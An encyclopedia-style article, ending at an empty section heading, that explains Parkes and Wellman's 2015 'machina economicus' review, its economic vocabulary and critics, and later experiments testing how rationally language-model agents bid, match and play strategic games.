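# Parkes and Wellman's "Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence" (Science, 2015)

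## The 2015 article, its sources and its readers

*Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (2015) is a six-page review article by the computer scientists David Parkes of Harvard University and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan. It appeared on 17 July 2015 in Science's special issue *Artificial Intelligence*, alongside reviews of machine learning and natural language processing. It covers the overlap between AI and economics. Economists have long built theories around *homo economicus*, an idealised person who always takes the best available action given their preferences and beliefs. Parkes and Wellman observed that AI researchers are trying to build something close to that person, and named the machine version *machina economicus*. They then asked what rules such machines would need in an "economy of AIs", where agents with different owners transact with one another,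 with firms and with people.

Parkes designs the rules of markets, while Wellman has worked more on the traders. Parkes's doctoral thesis dealt with auctions in which people bid for bundles of goods over several rounds. Parkes's curriculum vitae (2026) lists a $200,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, for a project called "Mechanism Design for Multiple AIs". The grant began in August 2015, the month after the article. In the early 1990s Wellman was writing programs that solved distributed problems by running a small competitive economy, and Wellman's *Trading Agents* (2011) sets out principles of strategic reasoning for software that buys and sells in electronic markets.

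Parkes and Wellman were writing before large language models (LLMs) and LLM agents made their question a practical one. A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An LLM agent is such a model set up to take actions, such as bidding or ranking options, as well as produce text.

### The vocabulary the two fields share

In *The unintended consequences of rationality* (2015), an interview Harvard SEAS released on the article's publication day, Parkes credited the exchange between AI and economics to a "shared language of utility, probability, and reasoning about others". Most of the later disagreements are about this language, so it is worth learning properly.

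An agent has *preferences* over outcomes, which a utility function u turns into numbers, and *beliefs* about the state of the world, which are probabilities p. The expected utility of an action a is the average of its utilities over the possible states s, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each state is:

EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) × u(a, s)

A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a program is buying a part worth $100 to the program's owner, and utility is measured in dollars gained. The part costs $50 today. The program assigns a probability of 0.6 to a price of $30 tomorrow and 0.4 to a price of $90. Buying now gains $50, while waiting gains an average of 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10 = $46, so the program should buy. If it assigned 0.7 to the lower price and 0.3 to the higher one, waiting would gain an average of $52, and it should wait.

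If the price does fall the next day, the program that bought was unlucky but not irrational. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian make the general point in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that even perfect rationality does not require omniscience, because the expectation is based on the agent's own beliefs.

Decisions are harder when other agents are involved, because some of the probabilities are then about what those agents will do, and they are reasoning too. Game theory, the mathematics of such situations, uses the concept of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Take a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays their own bid. Ann values the item at $10 and Bob at $7, both know this, and ties go to Ann. If both bid $7, Ann wins and gains $3. This is an equilibrium because Ann would pay more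 if she bid higher and lose the item if she bid lower, and Bob could win only by paying more than the item is worth to him. But $7 is the right bid for Ann only because Bob bids $7. If he bid $5, she could win with $5 and save $2.

If the highest bidder instead pays the second-highest bid, Ann can bid her true value of $10 without considering Bob's bid. If his bid is lower, she wins and pays his bid, and no other winning bid would have lowered that price. If his bid is higher, she loses an item that would have cost her more than it is worth to her. Bidding her true value is a *dominant strategy*, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the other players do. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof when reporting one's true preferences is a dominant strategy.

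*Mechanism design* is the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested players produce a desired outcome. One of its central results, which Parkes brought up in the Harvard interview, is the revelation principle. If rational players reach a certain outcome under a complicated set of rules, each following their equilibrium strategy, the designer could instead ask everyone for their preferences and have a program play those same strategies for them. Lying to the program would only make it play worse for the liar. So a designer can consider only mechanisms in which players have no reason to lie, without losing any outcome that rational players could have reached under other rules. The argument assumes that players are rational, which is why machines are an interesting case.

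### Where the ideas came from

Twenty years earlier, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin's book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) had applied game theory to protocols between computers of different makes and owners. Their shorter article, *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation* (1994), explains why such protocols are useful. Computers that control switching nodes or storage can do their own jobs better by reaching agreements with other computers. No central authority can order them to cooperate, since each serves its own owner, but their designers can agree on rules that make cooperation beneficial to each machine. Rosenschein and Zlotkin thus considered two societies, the designers who negotiate the rules and the machines that operate under them. They also warned that good rules depend heavily on the domain.

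A year later, Wellman's *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (1995) made much of the 2015 argument in three pages. In his view, every decision a program makes allocates resources to one activity and withholds them from another. Wellman started from a rule by the AI pioneer Allen Newell that an agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. This rule gives little help in the usual case, where several actions achieve several goals to different degrees and with different drawbacks. Expected utility handles that case. Wellman took from economics a fairly thin idea of rationality, which requires coherence between what an agent believes, wants and does but doesn't dictate what it should want.

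He also had a more practical reason. Designers of software agents often do not control the protocol their agents will use to interact with others, and then the market is the default interface that society already provides.

Russell and Subramanian supplied the main reservation. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility at every instant, but computing the best action takes time, so no such agent exists in any non-trivial environment. AI researchers had mostly settled for programs that would eventually reach the right answer, such as a chess program that finds the best move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian proposed to optimise over programs instead of actions. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program does best in a given environment among all the programs its machine can run, with computation time counted against each program. This standard is demanding,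 but some program can meet it.

Their survey of earlier work includes a result that is important for an economy of AIs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. If they play a known, fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited reasoning ability defect throughout, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that when the players are simple automata with memory below a certain limit, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. A limit on computing power can therefore reverse the prediction for ideal agents.

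### The thesis

AI researchers try to build rational agents, and Parkes and Wellman argued that they may come close enough for economic theory to apply to the results. If they do, economists' theories of how rules *should* be designed may suit machines better than they suit people, because those theories assume rational participants and machines would fit that assumption more closely. The economist Hal Varian had made a similar suggestion in 1995. Parkes and Wellman also expected the resulting rules to look quite different from current ones, which people wrote for people.

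The thesis is hedged, since agents need not be perfectly rational for the theory to describe them usefully. But it depends heavily on agents being "close enough" to the ideal, and Neyman's result is a reason to worry about that, since agents that fall only slightly short may behave quite differently.

Three disputes follow. The first is whether AI agents, especially LLM agents, are rational enough for the theory to describe them, which researchers have since tested directly. The second is whether market rules work better with such agents than with people, since the agents may make their own kinds of mistakes. The third is what an economy of AI agents needs besides well-designed rules, such as a way to know whose agent one is dealing with and who pays when it does harm.

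### What readers took from it

The article's first popular readers thought Parkes was making a bolder claim than he was. Harvard's engineering school introduced an interview with him by contrasting erratic humans with well-conceived algorithms, which it said do make rational decisions. A few paragraphs later, Parkes said that perfect rationality is out of reach in many complex settings and will almost surely remain so, and that *machina economicus* "may need its own economic theories". His example of success was a single restricted game, a two-player form of poker that researchers had effectively solved after decades of work.

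He also described how an AI might buy a house for someone. It would show the client pairs of houses and ask which they prefer, until it had modelled their preferences well enough to shop for them. It could also learn from everyday behaviour, but Parkes told Harvard SEAS that this presupposes people already choose rationally for themselves. This point seems to deserve more attention than it got. If an AI learns its goals from someone inconsistent, those goals will be inconsistent too, even if it optimises flawlessly, so human irrationality can re-enter an economy of AIs through the preferences the agents serve.

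Later in 2015, Parkes gave an example of rule design in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning*. Search engines once charged advertisers whatever they bid. Advertisers built robots that bid just enough to hold their place on the page, the robots reacted to one another, and bids rose and crashed in a sawtooth pattern that overloaded the system. The cycles settled down when Google charged the next-highest bid instead. The problem was the same as in Ann and Bob's auction, but on a much larger scale, and the new rule reduced the reward for guessing what others would do. Parkes also raised a harder case, in which an agent buys up a drug in case it can be resold at a profit, someone who needs the drug goes without, and it is unclear who is liable.

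Parkes extended the programme in *On AI, Markets and Machine Learning* (2017), a keynote to the main conference on multi-agent systems. The abstract does not mention the article, but in it Parkes writes that an "agent-mediated economy" is almost here, and is promising so long as AIs represent people's preferences and the designs capture society's values. The first theme he lists is that designers must elicit preferences rather than assume they know them. He adds that machine learning can help write the rules AIs trade under, and reports that it has already matched the findings of 35 years of auction theory.

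The most hostile reading came from Gregory Daneke of Arizona State University, in *Machina-economicus or homo-complexicus* (2020). Daneke writes from the perspective of complexity economics, which treats the economy as a system of many adapting agents whose interactions produce patterns that nobody planned. Daneke argues that economists have had decades of evidence against *homo economicus* and that AI now lets them avoid acting on it. They can replace real people and institutions with simple machine models, get the results the old theory predicts, and present ideology as logic.

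On Daneke's account, most of what makes an economy interesting would go missing. Economies are normally out of equilibrium, and bubbles and crashes may be the rule rather than shocks to a stable system. People act from reciprocity, altruism and morality as well as for gain. Institutions shape the people in them and change in turn, so history matters. *Machina economicus* also looks to Daneke like a step backwards, because AI methods first entered economics as a challenge to orthodox theory, through simulations in which agents followed simple rules and large structures grew from their interaction.

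Part of this criticism does not apply to Parkes and Wellman. Daneke takes them to believe that neither AI nor economics needs significant modification, but they predicted novel rules, and Parkes said he expected to need new theory. Daneke's *homo economicus* is also greedy and has complete information, while the version that AI researchers borrowed need not be greedy or fully informed. An agent that gives its owner's money to famine relief, acting on mistaken beliefs about where the famine is, can still be perfectly rational in Wellman's sense.

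The objection about equilibrium is harder to answer. Equilibrium hardly matters in a strategy-proof mechanism, where each agent does best by being honest whatever the others do. But most markets are not strategy-proof, and the theory's predictions for them depend on agents reaching an equilibrium, which the advertising robots did not do. Parkes concludes that someone should change the rules, while Daneke could fairly reply that markets produce this sawtooth pattern when nobody has found the right rule yet. The episode is consistent with both readings, and Daneke's argument doesn't settle which is right because it is based on the history of economic thought rather than on how artificial traders behave.

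Other authors have cited the article for narrower purposes. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of how different fields define rationality, cites it once, for the use of expected utility in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Expected utility has a poor record of describing how people choose, but in reinforcement learning it serves as a standard for what the program should do next. That use is the least controversial point in the article, and it doesn't support the further claim that the finished agents will meet the standard.

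Hou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Machina Economicus*, credit the name to Parkes and Wellman. They study energy markets in which households with solar panels and electric cars both buy and sell power, and they want software to do the trading. Their example is a robotic taxi that bids for passengers, sets fares, chooses when to charge and sells power back to the grid. Hou and colleagues concede that perfect rationality is unachievable with finite computing power, but they are less cautious than the 2015 article. They say that *machina economicus* respects the idealised assumptions, whereas the article only supposed that AIs might come to do so. They also cite Daneke's complaint about mainstream economics with approval, but still use the term that Daneke wrote against. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (2021) uses the term more carefully, to mean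 an approximate counterpart of *homo economicus*. Its agents are separate learning programs with bounded rationality, which learn from observed data without any built-in economic model.

Some works are relevant to the article because they ask the same question, though they are not part of its citation record. *Rational Choice and Artificial Intelligence* (2017) imagines an economy in which machines make every decision and concludes that it would probably look neoclassical. It adds that if half the decision-makers were human, the economy would be half neoclassical and half behavioural. That claim is doubtful, because markets do not average the behaviour of their participants. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues, by contrast, that equilibrium can magnify even slight differences between how people and AI agents behave.

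*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) notes that economic models contain no natural language, while language will heavily influence how LLM agents reason and interact. A change of wording that leaves every price and probability the same makes no difference to *homo economicus*, but it might make a difference to an LLM agent. On how rational current agents are, *An Economy of AI Agents* concludes that the evidence so far leaves "a lot to be desired".

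## Whether AI agents can be treated as rational

Parkes and Wellman called it an empirical question whether AI agents would come close enough to perfect rationality for economic theory to describe them usefully. The theory could work for AI agents in one kind of market and fail in another, so the answer depends heavily on which examples one looks at.

### An agent's reward and its designer's goal

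To apply the theory to a machine, one has to know its preferences. The reward function someone wrote for it can be a misleading guide to them, as Parkes and Wellman explained with an example by Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis (2010). A simulated bird lives in a small grid of corridors with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears elsewhere. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, and the obvious reward is one point per worm.

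Rewarding a simulated bird only for eating worms works if the bird can plan far enough ahead. If it can look only three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away, every plan it considers earns zero, so it has no reason to prefer one direction to another. Sorg, Singh and Lewis added a reward for going to places the bird had not visited recently. The bird then kept moving through the corridors, came within reach of more worms and ate more of them, though the bonus would not help a bird with unlimited foresight.

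Someone who inferred the bird's preferences from its choices would correctly conclude that it likes novelty as well as worms, but would be wrong to conclude the same about its designer. So an agent's choices may not reveal what its owner wants, even when they are coherent.

### Poker, hotel rooms and airport patrols

In heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker, two players bet in fixed amounts. The game has more than 10¹³ information sets, which are situations as one player sees them: their own cards and the betting so far, but not the opponent's cards. The programs that solved it learned by *regret matching*. After each round, the program works out how much better it would have done with each alternative action, and adds this to a running total for that action, its regret R(a). It then picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

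p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ_b max(R(b), 0)

Suppose a program plays rock in rock–paper–scissors and loses a point to paper. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, while scissors would have won a point, so its regret is 2. In the next round the program chooses its move in proportion to these regrets, playing paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If two programs that follow this rule play a zero-sum game against each other for long enough, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Poker programs apply a version of the rule at every information set.

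Michael Bowling's group at the University of Alberta announced in January 2015 that it had effectively solved two-player limit Texas hold'em. A perfect opponent could still beat the group's program, but by so little per hand that a lifetime of play would be too short to detect the advantage. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's programs have since beaten top professionals at no-limit poker, first Libratus against one opponent at a time and then Pluribus against several at once.

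Two-player poker suits the theory well because one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy then guarantees a minimum average result whatever the opponent does, so the program doesn't need to predict its opponent. In most economic situations, an equilibrium strategy doesn't provide this guarantee.

The Trading Agent Competition was closer to an ordinary market. Research teams entered programs that acted as travel agents, each assembling trips for eight clients from flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets. Hotel prices became final only when the auctions closed, so nearly every program had to predict them. In the 2002 tournament, Wellman's team made its predictions by computing the prices at which demand for rooms would equal supply if every program took prices as given and shopped optimally. A rival entry used machine learning on records of earlier games. The two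 methods were about equally accurate, though Wellman's team used no historical data.

None of the competing programs was perfectly rational, so this result suggests that a market can behave as the theory predicts even without perfectly rational participants. But this market had eight programs buying for 64 clients, so individual mistakes could have canceled out. That would be less likely in a negotiation between two agents.

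Security games apply the theory to guards and attackers. Suppose one patrol has to cover two airport terminals, and a successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at the first terminal and 1 at the second. If the patrol guards the first terminal with probability p, the attacker can expect 3(1 − p) there and p at the second. These are equal at p = 3/4, where the attacker expects 0.75 at either terminal. A patrol that always guarded the first terminal would let the attacker expect 1 at the second. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program of this kind in 2007 to randomise their checkpoints and patrols. This is good evidence that the theory can be used to give practical advice, but weaker evidence about AI agents, since the attackers are people.

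### The case for other models

One objection to treating AI agents as rational is that economists infer people's preferences from their choices only because they cannot look inside people's heads, whereas an AI agent is a program and could be modeled as one. Neyman's result on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma supports this view, because he got the right prediction only by accounting for the machines' memory limits.

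Traders usually can't read their rivals' code, and even someone who has all of a language model's weights can rarely tell what it will do without running it. In such cases, making an assumption about the agent's goals may still be the best available way to predict its behavior.

The computer scientist Yoav Shoham has doubted that agents will reach an equilibrium when there are several. If two delivery robots meet in a corridor, they can both keep left or both keep right. Either is an equilibrium, but even perfectly rational robots may collide, because they can't work out from rationality alone which one to expect. A designer can add a convention, as Rosenschein and Zlotkin proposed, or choose rules that give each agent a dominant strategy. Without one of these, it seems that Shoham is right and that making the agents more rational would not help.

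The economist John Horton offered a third way to model language models in 2023. He suggested that they may be implicit models of people, because they learn from text that people wrote, and called them *homo silicus*. According to Lu, Dhanda and colleagues' *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026), Horton found that GPT-3 reproduced well-known findings about people on fairness, sharing money and the preference for leaving things as they are. He could also shift its choices by giving it a different political outlook in the prompt. If Horton is right, understanding an economy of LLM agents would require behavioural economics, the study of how people actually choose, more than the theory of ideal agents.

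### Language models choosing alone

Early tests supported treating AI agents as rational. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 Turbo was more economically rational than people in several kinds of individual decision, and the 2024 STEER benchmark tested language models on textbook questions in decision theory. But an agent that can answer textbook questions may still make poor decisions when nobody has given it the relevant facts.

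In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) gave LLM agents jobs that required them to discover facts. For example, an agent might set prices for 100 periods without knowing demand, learning only from the resulting sales. Other agents bought equipment of unknown quality or matched workers to tasks. Each job has a best action that can be calculated, so researchers can measure how far an agent falls short of it. Among models released between May 2024 and November 2025, the newer ones generally scored higher.

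Fish and colleagues also tested choices with no right answer, such as whether to take a smaller sum now or a larger one later. They scored each model on how consistent its choices were and how well it did the same task when given one clear goal. Most recent models did well on both, and rewording the question about patience in 36 ways made little difference to the answers. This is evidence against treating such choices as noise.

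In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found some human-like behaviour in the models. They asked twelve models sixteen classic questions from psychology, 100 times each. In one question, you have received $1,000 and choose between a further $500 for certain and a coin flip for $1,000 or nothing. In a paired question, you have received $2,000 and choose between a certain loss of $500 and a coin flip between losing $1,000 and losing nothing. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first question and gamble in the second, but an expected-utility maximiser who cares only about final wealth would choose the same way in both.

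On the six questions about preferences, larger and newer models answered more like humans. Claude 2 gave the human answer to one question, and its successor, Claude 3 Opus, did so on four. On the ten questions about beliefs, such as how to update a probability, larger and newer models were more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two rationally, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback gives models human tastes, while more data and computing power help them find correct statistical answers. On this evidence, Horton was about half right. Telling a model to act as a rational investor helped only modestly.

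All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and they answered without the long written reasoning that newer models produce first, which seems to matter a lot. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several model families and found that they complied more with the axioms of expected utility when they reasoned before answering. They examined one small model, Qwen3-4B, in detail by offering it choices such as one between a 10% chance of $100, worth $10 on average, and a certain $5. With reasoning on, the model started accepting gambles almost exactly where their average value overtook the certain sum. It showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, but it still strongly avoided gambles with unknown odds.

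Reasoning also made models overreact to emotional instructions. When Tak and colleagues told models to feel even mild fear, the models never gambled, whatever the odds. They did this because they reasoned that the user wanted them to act afraid. A frightened person gambles less but still responds to a good enough offer. Neutral rewording may change a model's choices little, but an emotional instruction can make it ignore the payoffs altogether. This is worrying when an agent reads messages from the other party to a deal, who could include such an instruction.

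Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, come closest to modelling the agent as a program. A language model gives every possible next word a score u and picks among them at random, with higher scores more likely. For options A and B, the odds are

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B) / τ)

where τ is a setting that controls randomness. Economists use the same formula for human choices, but they have to estimate the scores. In seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster could read them directly, and for five commercial models they estimated them from choices or reported probabilities. Each model chose between investments described by average return and risk, and answered with a single letter.

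All twelve models preferred an investment with higher return and lower risk. Their rankings were also nearly always transitive: if a model preferred A to B and B to C, it preferred A to C. This matters in a market because a trader could repeatedly take money from an agent with circular preferences. The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third option that was inferior to both of the others, which should make no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score corresponds to a threefold change in the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The models mostly kept the original two in the same order, so the distortion affects choices mainly when two options are close.

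The models were all averse to risk, but to very different degrees. Suppose one investment has an average return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% (a measure of how far returns typically stray from the average), and another has an average return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. By Buchanan and Foster's estimates, GPT-4o would tend to choose the first and GPT-4o mini the second. Neither choice is irrational, but an owner who gave no instructions about risk would get a different portfolio from each model. Buchanan and Foster also trained a small Llama model to have a chosen attitude to risk, so owners need not accept the default.

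Their Qwen 3 models were risk-averse when they answered immediately, whereas Tak and colleagues' smaller Qwen 3 model was close to risk-neutral after reasoning. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that reasoning before answering might change an agent's apparent preferences.

### Language models against other players

It is harder to say what counts as a mistake when another player is involved. Lu and colleagues had models play classic games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first, and found that they cooperated too much and responded too weakly to changes in the payoffs. The extra cooperation is not clearly irrational, since a rational agent need not be selfish and its owner may prefer a considerate one. The weak response to payoffs is stronger evidence against rationality, because even a generous agent should usually respond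 when being generous means giving up more.

To remedy this, Lu and colleagues solved the games for a given set of preferences and trained GPT-4o on the solutions and the reasoning behind them. They trained a selfish version to maximise its own payoff and a moral version to also take into account what would happen if everyone acted as it did. They then had the models set prices as one of two competing sellers. Under instructions that stressed competition, the selfish version charged the Nash equilibrium price, the moral version charged less and untrained GPT-4o charged somewhat more. Under instructions that nudged them towards collusion, all three charged more than the equilibrium price. So training can bring an agent's behaviour closer to the theory, but the wording of its instructions still affects what it does.

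The *beauty contest* tests how players reason about one another. Everyone picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and you should pick 33. If they all work that out, you should pick 22, and so on down to 0, the equilibrium. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 versions of the game, 50 times each, that people had played in earlier experiments. The table shows average guesses in two of these, where the models' opponents were undergraduates. The best reply is calculated from the average human guess.

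| Player | Target: half the average | Target: two-thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 27.1 | 36.7 |
| Best reply to those people | about 13 | about 24 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Every model guessed closer to the equilibrium than people did, but guessing closer doesn't always mean playing well. Llama was closest and would have done badly against these students, while Claude Sonnet was almost exactly right in the first game. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* sums up the study by saying that models often play "too smart" and lose, which fits Llama and Gemini better than the two GPT models.

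With only two players and a target of two-thirds of the average, the game is much simpler to solve. If the guesses are a and b, their average is (a + b)/2 and the target is (a + b)/3. The target is below the midpoint between the guesses, so the lower guess always wins, and 0 is a dominant strategy. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o read the models' 500 explanations for this version, and it found this point in none of them. People also do poorly, with only 10% of students and 37% of an audience at academic conferences on decision-making choosing 0 in the original experiment.

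The prompt may partly explain this. Each model was told that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, who were first-year students in half of these games. A model that takes this literally should reason like a first-year student. But the models were told the same thing when their opponents were experts, and none stated the dominant strategy then either.

The models in that study are much weaker than current ones. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) tested models up to September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, on card games. A program generated new games for the test so that no model could have memorised the solutions. The researchers computed exact equilibria for 27 two-player betting games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategies. The five strongest models broke even on average, while the three weakest lost about 0.9 chips per deal. GPT-6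 Astra chose an action as good as any available in 99.1% of its decisions.

A player can break even against an equilibrium player and still be easy to exploit. In rock–paper–scissors, someone who always plays rock will break even on average against an opponent who plays all three moves at random, but will lose every time to anyone who notices the habit. The strongest models have a similar habit. In a given situation where an equilibrium player would randomise, they almost always give the same answer. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this, but the true figure could be higher because they assumed equilibrium play in the rest of the model's moves.

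They also had models play against fixed programs. When the rulebook disclosed the opponent's program, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as possible. When it did not, GPT-5.4 achieved 81% of the possible improvement over the worst response, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 71%. Some loss was inevitable, because nobody could play perfectly against a hidden strategy in a single deal. But as in the beauty contest, the models seem better at finding the best reply to a known opponent than at guessing what an unknown one will do.

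These games are zero-sum, like poker, so they do not test Shoham's worry about several equilibria. Shadarevian and colleagues also built a market and a negotiation, where both sides can gain, and found that nearly the same models did best. In those two settings they compared the models only with one another, so the results do not show how close any model came to an equilibrium.

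## Whether market rules work better with AI agents than with people

The boldest claim in the 2015 article is that AI agents, even if only roughly rational, might suit economists' rules better than people do. Parkes and Wellman took this idea from Varian, who had introduced mechanism design to builders of online commerce in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents* (1995). People sometimes misreport their preferences even when telling the truth is their best strategy, as some medical graduates do when they rank hospitals in the US residency match. Parkes and Wellman expected AI agents to be truthful in such cases and not to waste computing power on guessing what others would do. They added that mechanisms for machines "need not be simple", since people would not have to understand them.

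### When honesty is the best strategy

Suppose an item is worth $30 to a bidder in a second-price auction. The table shows what the bidder gains from an honest bid, a low one and a high one, against two possible rival bids.

| Bid | Rival bids $25 | Rival bids $35 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (too low) | Loses the item, gains $0 | Loses the item, gains $0 |
| $30 (honest) | Wins, pays $25, gains $5 | Loses the item, gains $0 |
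| $40 (too high) | Wins, pays $25, gains $5 | Wins, pays $35, loses $5 |

The auction is strategy-proof because the honest bid, here $30, never does worse than any other. But a wrong bid often costs nothing, so someone could bid badly for a long time before losing any money by it. A bid of $20 does harm only if the rival bids between $20 and $30, and a bid of $40 only if the rival bids between $30 and $40.

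Strategy-proofness is stronger than *incentive compatibility*, which requires only that honest reports form an equilibrium. This means honesty is a bidder's best strategy if the others are honest too, so the bidder still has to trust them to report honestly. The revelation principle generally guarantees only this weaker property.

Parkes and Wellman illustrated the principle with search advertising, where the switch from first-price to second-price rules had calmed the bidding wars between advertisers' bots. Search engines later began to offer proxy bidders, programs that follow an advertiser's instructions and bid on its behalf. These changes moved some of the strategy from the advertisers' own bots into the auction rules and some into a program run by the search engine. The revelation principle implies that a designer could in theory move all of it, so that advertisers would only have to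 state their preferences.

Parkes and Wellman added that neither redesign is formally incentive-compatible. This is because a results page has several advertising positions. Suppose a click is worth $10 to an advertiser whose rivals bid $8 and $2, and the top position brings 100 clicks while the next brings 80. If the advertiser honestly bids $10, it wins the top position at $8 a click and gains $200. If it bids $5, it wins the next position at $2 a click and gains $640.

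### Whether machines need simple rules

On the contrary view, even a strategy-proof mechanism can be too complicated for a machine. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, with human players in mind. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if, at any point where a player could first depart from truthful play, the worst possible outcome of staying truthful is at least as good as the best possible outcome of departing.

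The sealed-bid auction fails this test. If a bidder values the item at $30, the worst result of bidding honestly is a gain of zero, while the best result of bidding $20 is to win the item for almost nothing and gain nearly $30. To see that honesty is still better, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each bid the rival might make.

An ascending clock auction implements the same rule without requiring this reasoning. The price rises in small steps, and at each one a bidder either stays or leaves for good. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the runner-up left. If a bidder values the item at $30 and the price is $20, leaving gains nothing, while staying until $30 can't lose money. Above $30, staying can only lose money. A perfectly rational agent would do equally well in both auctions.

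Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether language models bid correctly in auctions. Their main reference list does not include the 2015 article, but Parkes co-wrote both and the question is much the same. Three bidders drew private values from $0 to $49. In sealed-bid auctions, all four models bid too low on average, by between $0.50 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and $5.30 (Gemma 3 27B), and some bids were $10 to $20 off. In clock auctions, the average shortfall was between $0.10 and $1.20, and Gemma's was $0.30.

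Each model wrote a short plan before it bid, and the most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, but here it only risks losing the item. The clock helped even though it didn't reveal when rivals left, and it also helped models that never stated the rule for when to leave. On average, Claude left about 27 cents from its value when it stated the rule and 43 cents from it when it did not.

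Zhu and colleagues also had the models apply to schools under *deferred acceptance*. Each student applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, where they may displace someone the school was holding, and this continues until the rejections stop. Because no place is final before then, a student rejected by a popular school is no worse off at the next one. Ranking schools truthfully is therefore a dominant strategy for students.

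With four students and four single-seat schools, the models put an average of 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. The prompt gave each student's true ranking, so the models only had to copy it, and most of these errors were probably attempts at strategy. When Zhu and colleagues briefly explained that a rejection redirects a student rather than eliminating them, the error rate fell to 0.2%. A similar note in the auction, explaining that a bid determines whether you win and not what you pay, cut the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95. The auction result is less certain because it narrowly misses statistical significance after a correction for the twenty prompts they tried.

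They also tried an obviously strategy-proof version of the school match, in which students say one at a time whether a given school is their favourite of those remaining. Claude answered wrongly in 16 of 194 decisions and Gemma in 3 of 210, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash made no mistakes. These rates can't be compared with error rates for full rankings, so the experiment does not show that the step-by-step version works better.

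The models made larger errors when prompts encouraged them to think about one another. When a prompt asked what the other bidders would do, the average error rose from $3.16 to $3.93. When models playing students were asked what others expected them to do, the average ranking error rose from 4.2% to 9.1%, and Gemma's rose from 2.6% to 14.3%. Asking them to plan for a first rejection raised the average to 7.8%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that when a model hasn't understood that truthful reporting is optimal, such prompts give it more material for second-guessing. Even without these prompts, 28% of the auction plans speculated about opponents, which is the wasted effort that Parkes and Wellman expected machines to avoid.

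Instructions from an owner could also increase errors. Telling the models to be risk-averse raised their average error in the auction from $3.20 to $4.71, although bidding below value does not reduce risk in this type of auction.

Zhu and colleagues chose models that made enough mistakes to study. They also ran the auctions with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models' bids differed from their values by only 3 cents on average, which left nothing for explanations to improve, and many of their plans contained a correct proof that honesty is optimal. This suggests that the need for simplicity came largely from the weaknesses of earlier models.

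But a confusing description could still mislead a strong model. One version of the rules accurately called the winner's payment a "price to win" set by the other bids. With this wording, Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfectly honest bids to an average error of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 12 cents to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In 145 plans, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook the auction for a first-price one and correctly derived the equilibrium for that format, in which each of three bidders bids two-thirds of their value. An agent with a value of $30 would then bid $20 and lose to a rival who bid $25. Mechanisms for machines may not need to be simple, but their descriptions still need testing on the models that will use them.

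### Comparisons with people

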